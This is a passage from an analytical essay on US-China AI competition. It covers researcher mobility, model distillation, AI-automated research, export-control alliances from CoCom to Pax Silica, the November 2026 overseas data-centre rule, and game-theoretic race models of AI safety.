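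China has tried to bring researchers home. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) examines scientists whom the government recruited from abroad early in their careers. The recruits were very good but usually not the best of their generation. After returning, they published more than similar scientists who had stayed overseas, mainly because they had more money and larger teams. Larger teams also give an experienced researcher more people to teach.

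China also tries to keep AI staff from leaving. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits make it harder for American companies to recruit or learn from these researchers. But they also keep Chinese researchers away from foreign colleagues, and the scientific boycott after the First World War suggests that this can hurt the side that imposes it. A Chinese researcher in California may also hesitate to go home for a job where they could lose their passport.

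### What papers, weights and distillation carry

Know-how can also cross borders when developers publish their methods. This probably now helps American developers more than Chinese ones, because DeepSeek describes its training in detail while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most details of theirs secret.

Distillation can get around some of that secrecy. If the stronger model's answers include worked reasoning, the weaker model can pick up methods as well as facts. DeepSeek tested this in its R1 paper with a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, in which it learned from its own attempts. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples from R1 gave it much of R1's skill and raised the score to 72.6 per cent. DeepSeek said that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger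 starting models and more reinforcement learning.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on this scale couldn't replace a model's basic training. But there were 20 times as many exchanges as examples in DeepSeek's experiment, so they could greatly improve how well a finished model reasons or writes code. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the problem, though US agencies have made similar accusations.

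A leaked Google memo from 2023, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, argued that AI laboratories had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stopped rivals from overtaking them. Chinese models have since lagged by an average of seven months, which suggests that know-how spreads quickly but doesn't show how it spreads. Moonshot, for example, has drawn on its founder's American training, other companies' papers and, if Anthropic is right, millions of Claude's answers. Distillation and published weights probably help followers most when they are trying to match an existing model, while people matter more for building a model unlike any before it.

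### When AI does the research

AI systems can now do some of the work that used to require rare specialists. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important part of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve took days to do the kind of tuning that had taken experts weeks. By September 2026, Amodei was describing AI that increasingly builds its own successors.

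If a model can choose experiments and fix a failing training run, its owner can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Publishing the weights would then spread research skill much faster than any number of returning scientists could. Keeping the weights private would slow that spread. A company might train a model on its own experiment records and use it only internally, and the model's skill would not move to a competitor when employees left. A competitor would then gain far more by stealing the weights than by hiring a few of the company's engineers.

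Human researchers could also come to carry less know-how when they move. An engineer who has mostly supervised AI agents may have less to teach a new employer than one who spent years fixing training runs by hand.

Automated research still needs compute, both to run AI agents and to test their ideas. A country with plenty of chips could make up for a shortage of experienced people by running more agents and experiments, while a country short of chips would have to keep relying on human judgement. As AI does more of the research, chip controls should matter more and where human researchers live should matter less.

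## Whether informal alliances restrain the competition or widen it

If chips matter more as AI does more of the research, so do the foreign suppliers that can sell them. The United States can't withhold the whole supply alone. For example, the Japanese company Tokyo Electron competes with the American chip-equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research. If such foreign suppliers ignored an American ban, American companies would lose their sales to China, which would buy slightly different machines instead.

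Washington has mostly sought other governments' help through informal alliances, which rest on understandings, declarations or parallel national rules instead of a binding treaty. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate and could take years, while officials have to revise export control lists whenever chips improve. A government that acts under its own law can also avoid naming China, which may make retaliation less likely. But a partner can interpret an understanding loosely, adopt it late or drop it.

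### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

Suppose two countries, A and B, make similar chipmaking tools, and each decides whether to sell them to a rival. The pay-offs in the table are invented and combine revenue with security. The first number in each pair is A's.

| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 7, 7 | 0, 9 |
| A sells | 9, 0 | 5, 5 |

Countries A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer withholding together (7 each) to selling together (5 each). But if B withholds, A gets 9 by selling instead of 7, and if B sells, A gets 5 by selling instead of nothing. A therefore does better by selling, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both sell and get 5 each.

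Repetition can change the result. Suppose the countries face the same choice every year, and each withholds until the other sells, then sells for ever. A country that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Let δ be the value today of one unit of pay-off a year from now. Cheating doesn't pay if

2 ≤ 2δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5

If the other country takes two years to notice, the cheating country gains the extra 2 in both years, and δ has to be at least 0.71. Suppliers therefore need to find out quickly what the others are selling. They also need to expect the arrangement to last, because a government that thinks its partner will drop the policy after an election has less to lose by cheating now.

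A could also pay B to withhold. If A is already withholding, B needs an extra 2 to do the same. But paying that leaves A with 5, the same as if both had sold. A payment makes sense only if A cares more than B about keeping the tools from the rival, or can offer something that A loses little by giving, such as access to its own chips.

Third, the United States can use legal force through its foreign direct product rules. If B would lose more than 2 in penalties for selling, it withholds as long as A does, and A keeps its full 7. A loses nothing by making the threat while B obeys, but the threat gives B's companies a reason to remove American parts, as Alcatel did with its satellites, and it stops working once they have done so.

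All this assumes that B can replace what A withholds. Nobody can replace ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so the Dutch government can stop their sale on its own. American and Japanese companies both make etching tools, so the two governments have to agree to stop those sales.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty. Members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

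In the early years the United States was also paying for much of Western Europe's recovery. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which let Washington cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Members shortened the lists of restricted goods during the 1950s as their economies recovered, and in 1957 Britain dropped the tighter restrictions that applied to China.

Central planning would probably have held back Soviet computing even without CoCom's controls, though Soviet computing is the usual evidence that they worked. Members restricted sales of fast computers until the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was still well behind. But Soviet factories were also poor at making cars and consumer goods, which the West was happy to help with. Fiat even supplied the design and much of the equipment for a huge car plant. The Soviet decision in the late 1960s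 to copy IBM's System/360 also guaranteed a lag of several years. The IBM machine had gone on sale in 1964, and the copies didn't appear until the early 1970s.

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled machines for shaping submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines quieter. But some had become quieter before the machines arrived, and John Walker, an American spying for Moscow, had been reporting how well the US Navy could track them. The shipyard's willingness to break the rules to get the machines still suggests that CoCom was withholding something useful.

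A trading-company employee reported the deal about three years after the first deliveries. With a delay that long, δ in the backfill game would have to be at least 0.79.

The United States had trouble using its laws to make determined allies restrict exports. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its ban on supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to cover foreign companies that used American licences. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies in delivering the equipment anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. CoCom hadn't agreed to these restrictions, so this was a case of Washington trying to go further than its partners wanted.

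### Weaker rules after the Cold War

CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994. Its main successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on common control lists and exchange information about some sales and refusals. Each government decides on its own licences, and none can veto another's exports.

Members apply the lists differently. In December 2013 they agreed to control some surveillance technology. EU members adopted the new wording routinely, according to Carnegie Endowment (2015), but the US Commerce Department took until May 2015 to propose its version, nearly three times as long as usual. Adding to the lists requires consensus, which became much harder to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 several members instead acted outside the arrangement, adopting similar national controls on quantum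 computers and advanced chip technology.

In January 2023, after talks in Washington, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding on export controls for chipmaking equipment. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect that July. The Dutch rule, which covered ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, took effect in September, almost eleven months after the American controls.

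In the meantime, Chinese customers' share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling older orders for equipment to make less advanced chips, so not all of the rise was stockpiling. But machines delivered before the deadline can keep producing chips for years.

This understanding probably restrained China more than Wassenaar did, because it required agreement from only the few governments whose companies make the tools. It also left gaps, and Washington later extended American law to some older ASML machines, until the Dutch government took over licensing them in September 2024. The MATCH Act would apply much stronger pressure of the same kind.

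### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Canada and Mexico aren't members. Members sign a common, nonbinding declaration and then make separate agreements with Washington.

The purpose of Pax Silica is less clear. Some commentators called it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), while the State Department has always described it as more about AI than chips. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* finds that it focuses less than Biden's policies did on restricting access to frontier AI, and more on what each partner can trade.

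In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan, which would matter most to any chip embargo, are not among the signatories. The signatories agreed to work together against unauthorised transfers of technology. They planned five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

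Bean found few concrete results from Pax Silica by mid-2026. They included a training programme with Stanford University and Pax Pass, a pilot project in Panama to track shipments, which could eventually help customs officers find smuggled chips. It is too early to judge Pax Silica's effect on AI, but so far it has done more to promote investment than to restrict sales.

| Arrangement | Members | Obligations | Record |
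|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–94 | 17 | Common lists, with a veto over exceptions | Kept some technology from the Soviet Union, but the effect on its progress is disputed |
| Wassenaar, since 1996 | 42, including Russia | Common lists, but national licensing | Uneven adoption, and Russia can block changes |
| Dutch-Japanese understanding, 2023 | 3 | Unpublished | Both partners restricted advanced tools, after a delay |
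| Pax Silica, since 2025 | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | None that are binding | Few finished projects |

### The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad

Washington returned to legally binding controls on 16 November 2026, when BIS filed a rule on overseas data centres. Chinese companies already needed a licence to put advanced chips in their own data centres abroad, but they could rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

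The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule applies worldwide, including when the chips' owner later takes on Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems for online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

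Computing power counts as significant when its total processing performance, added up across linked data centres, exceeds 12 million. That is roughly 760 H200s, which could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months (2,788,000 chip-hours / 760 ≈ 3,670 hours). A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to build a model that would have been impressive in 2024, but training a 2026 frontier model would take far too long.

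The rule's effect depends on how much of their compute Chinese developers rent. If they rented a quarter of it (an invented figure) and effective compute grew fourfold a year, losing all the rented compute would set them back ln(4/3) / ln 4 years, or about two and a half months. The delay would be shorter if they replaced some of the rented chips with H200s or Huawei chips.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted from these countries. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for this.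 American companies with data centres in the five countries don't need these licences, which gives them an advantage over local competitors.

BIS put Singapore on the new licence list at almost the same time as Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. A partner that faces restrictions anyway has less reason to adopt its own, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models had already shown allies that Washington might cut them off. But Singapore can't supply an alternative to Nvidia's chips, so the United States doesn't need its consent the way it needed the Dutch government's.

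Officials in Washington disagreed about the policy. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under scrutiny for possible chip diversion, but the Commerce Department had not. Partners may hesitate to give up sales for a policy that could change when a different department prevails.

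### What Trump and Xi settled

China also introduced export controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded them that October. When President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, China agreed to pause the expansion for a year, though the April controls stayed. The United States paused a rule that would have extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The two leaders announced no agreement on AI chips, and Trump said they hadn't discussed Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips. He announced the H200 sales separately, less than six weeks later.

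Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At their September summit, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)) and extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027. On 9 November, China extended its pause on the newer rare-earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

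Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced no public agreement on chip controls or rare earths. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's official summary mentioned neither, and that Chinese rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. The new American data-centre rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures if Washington enforced it (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

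Five days later, the same ministry extended another suspension until 27 January, this one of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States for non-military uses (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). Beijing apparently didn't think the rule justified ending the truce. But both Chinese suspensions expire before the 17 February deadline for data centres, so Beijing can still decide how to respond before the rule has its main effect.

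Short extensions may help the truce survive. In the backfill game, a side gains less by cheating if the other can respond soon, and each side can now respond within about two months. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned not to keep its side of a promise "all at once". Acting in stages also limits what either side can lose by trusting the other. Short extensions suit a truce better than a lasting agreement on chips, because a chip factory takes years to plan and its owner can't rely on a two-month promise.

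### How blocs could speed up the competition

A group of countries that restricts a rival may also alarm it. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, the other responds, and both end up worse off. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. This makes restraint harder with AI, because a country can use the same data centre to design medicines or to train a model to break into computers.

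China's public reaction fits the theory that informal alliances widen the competition. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle". A spokesman described the chip rule as "economic coercion" (Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026)). But Beijing would probably complain about any such measure, and its largest chip fund is older than Pax Silica. A Chinese programme that began or grew because of the alliance would be better evidence, but none has come to light.

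Alliances also pool money. Bean describes plans to combine investment from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati fund Mubadala. The public sums are small. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports a proposed fund of $250 million, about what the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend every three and a half hours in 2026. Members may gain more from easier access to chips than from the money. That access would speed up their own AI, and probably American companies' too, since those companies supply most of the hardware.

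Countries outside the bloc, or unhappy inside it, might form their own bloc. Few middle powers would pay for a cluster of 100,000 AI chips on their own, but ten of them could buy one together for about $400 million each. France and West Germany did something similar in 1970, when they created Airbus to compete with American aircraft manufacturers. Other countries joined, and Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. A joint AI developer would have to move much faster, and it would probably still need American chips, so the US government could slow or stop it.

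China offers partners free models instead. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration even though their national models are based on Qwen, so Chinese models have spread within the American-led group without causing either country to leave. A country that downloads a model takes on no obligation to China, but its programmers get used to Chinese tools and its companies have less reason to pay American developers. According to Reuters, the Trump administration is considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

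### What race models can show

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity.

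Take two teams that know each other's ability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

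A larger lead makes the race safer, as supporters of export controls argue, and more enmity makes it more dangerous, as critics of blocs fear. An alliance could increase both. To take invented numbers, if an alliance raised the lead (Δ) from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would rise to 50 per cent. An alliance therefore makes the race safer only if it increases the lead proportionally more than it increases enmity.

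Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams can make disaster more likely, and that a race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about each other's ability. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a less pessimistic conclusion about the second result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), finding that the effect of information depends on the kind of race. The formula suggests one reason, which is that a follower has little to gain by cutting corners if it learns it is far behind, but may take more risks if it learns it is close. An AI safety channel between Washington and Beijing could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on what each side learned from it.

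Both models are mainly about how much risk teams take. The Armstrong model holds ability fixed and leaves out time, so it can't show whether an alliance brings powerful AI forward. Economists' models of patent races come closer to showing this. If one programme has a constant 0.2 chance per year of succeeding, its average wait is 1/0.2, or five years. Two independent programmes at the same rate would produce the first success after two and a half years on average. In a 1979 model by Glenn Loury, each extra competitor makes the others invest less, but the first success still comes sooner. AI programmes aren't independent, since they copy one another and compete for the same chips, so a new bloc would probably bring powerful AI forward by much less than an independent programme would.

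### Whether China is racing

Some people think "race" misdescribes what China wants. They say American companies are trying to build a superhuman system first, while Beijing mostly wants factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this view, with targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of new kinds of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Beijing's decision to hold back H200s also fits it.

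But the 2017 plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the founder of DeepSeek has said his company wants to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. A government can also change its aims once it thinks a technology will decide its security. If Beijing has mainly been trying to spread the use of AI, an American-led bloc that treats it as a competitor for superintelligence might persuade it to start competing for it. This would raise e in the race model, because China would have more to lose from an American success.
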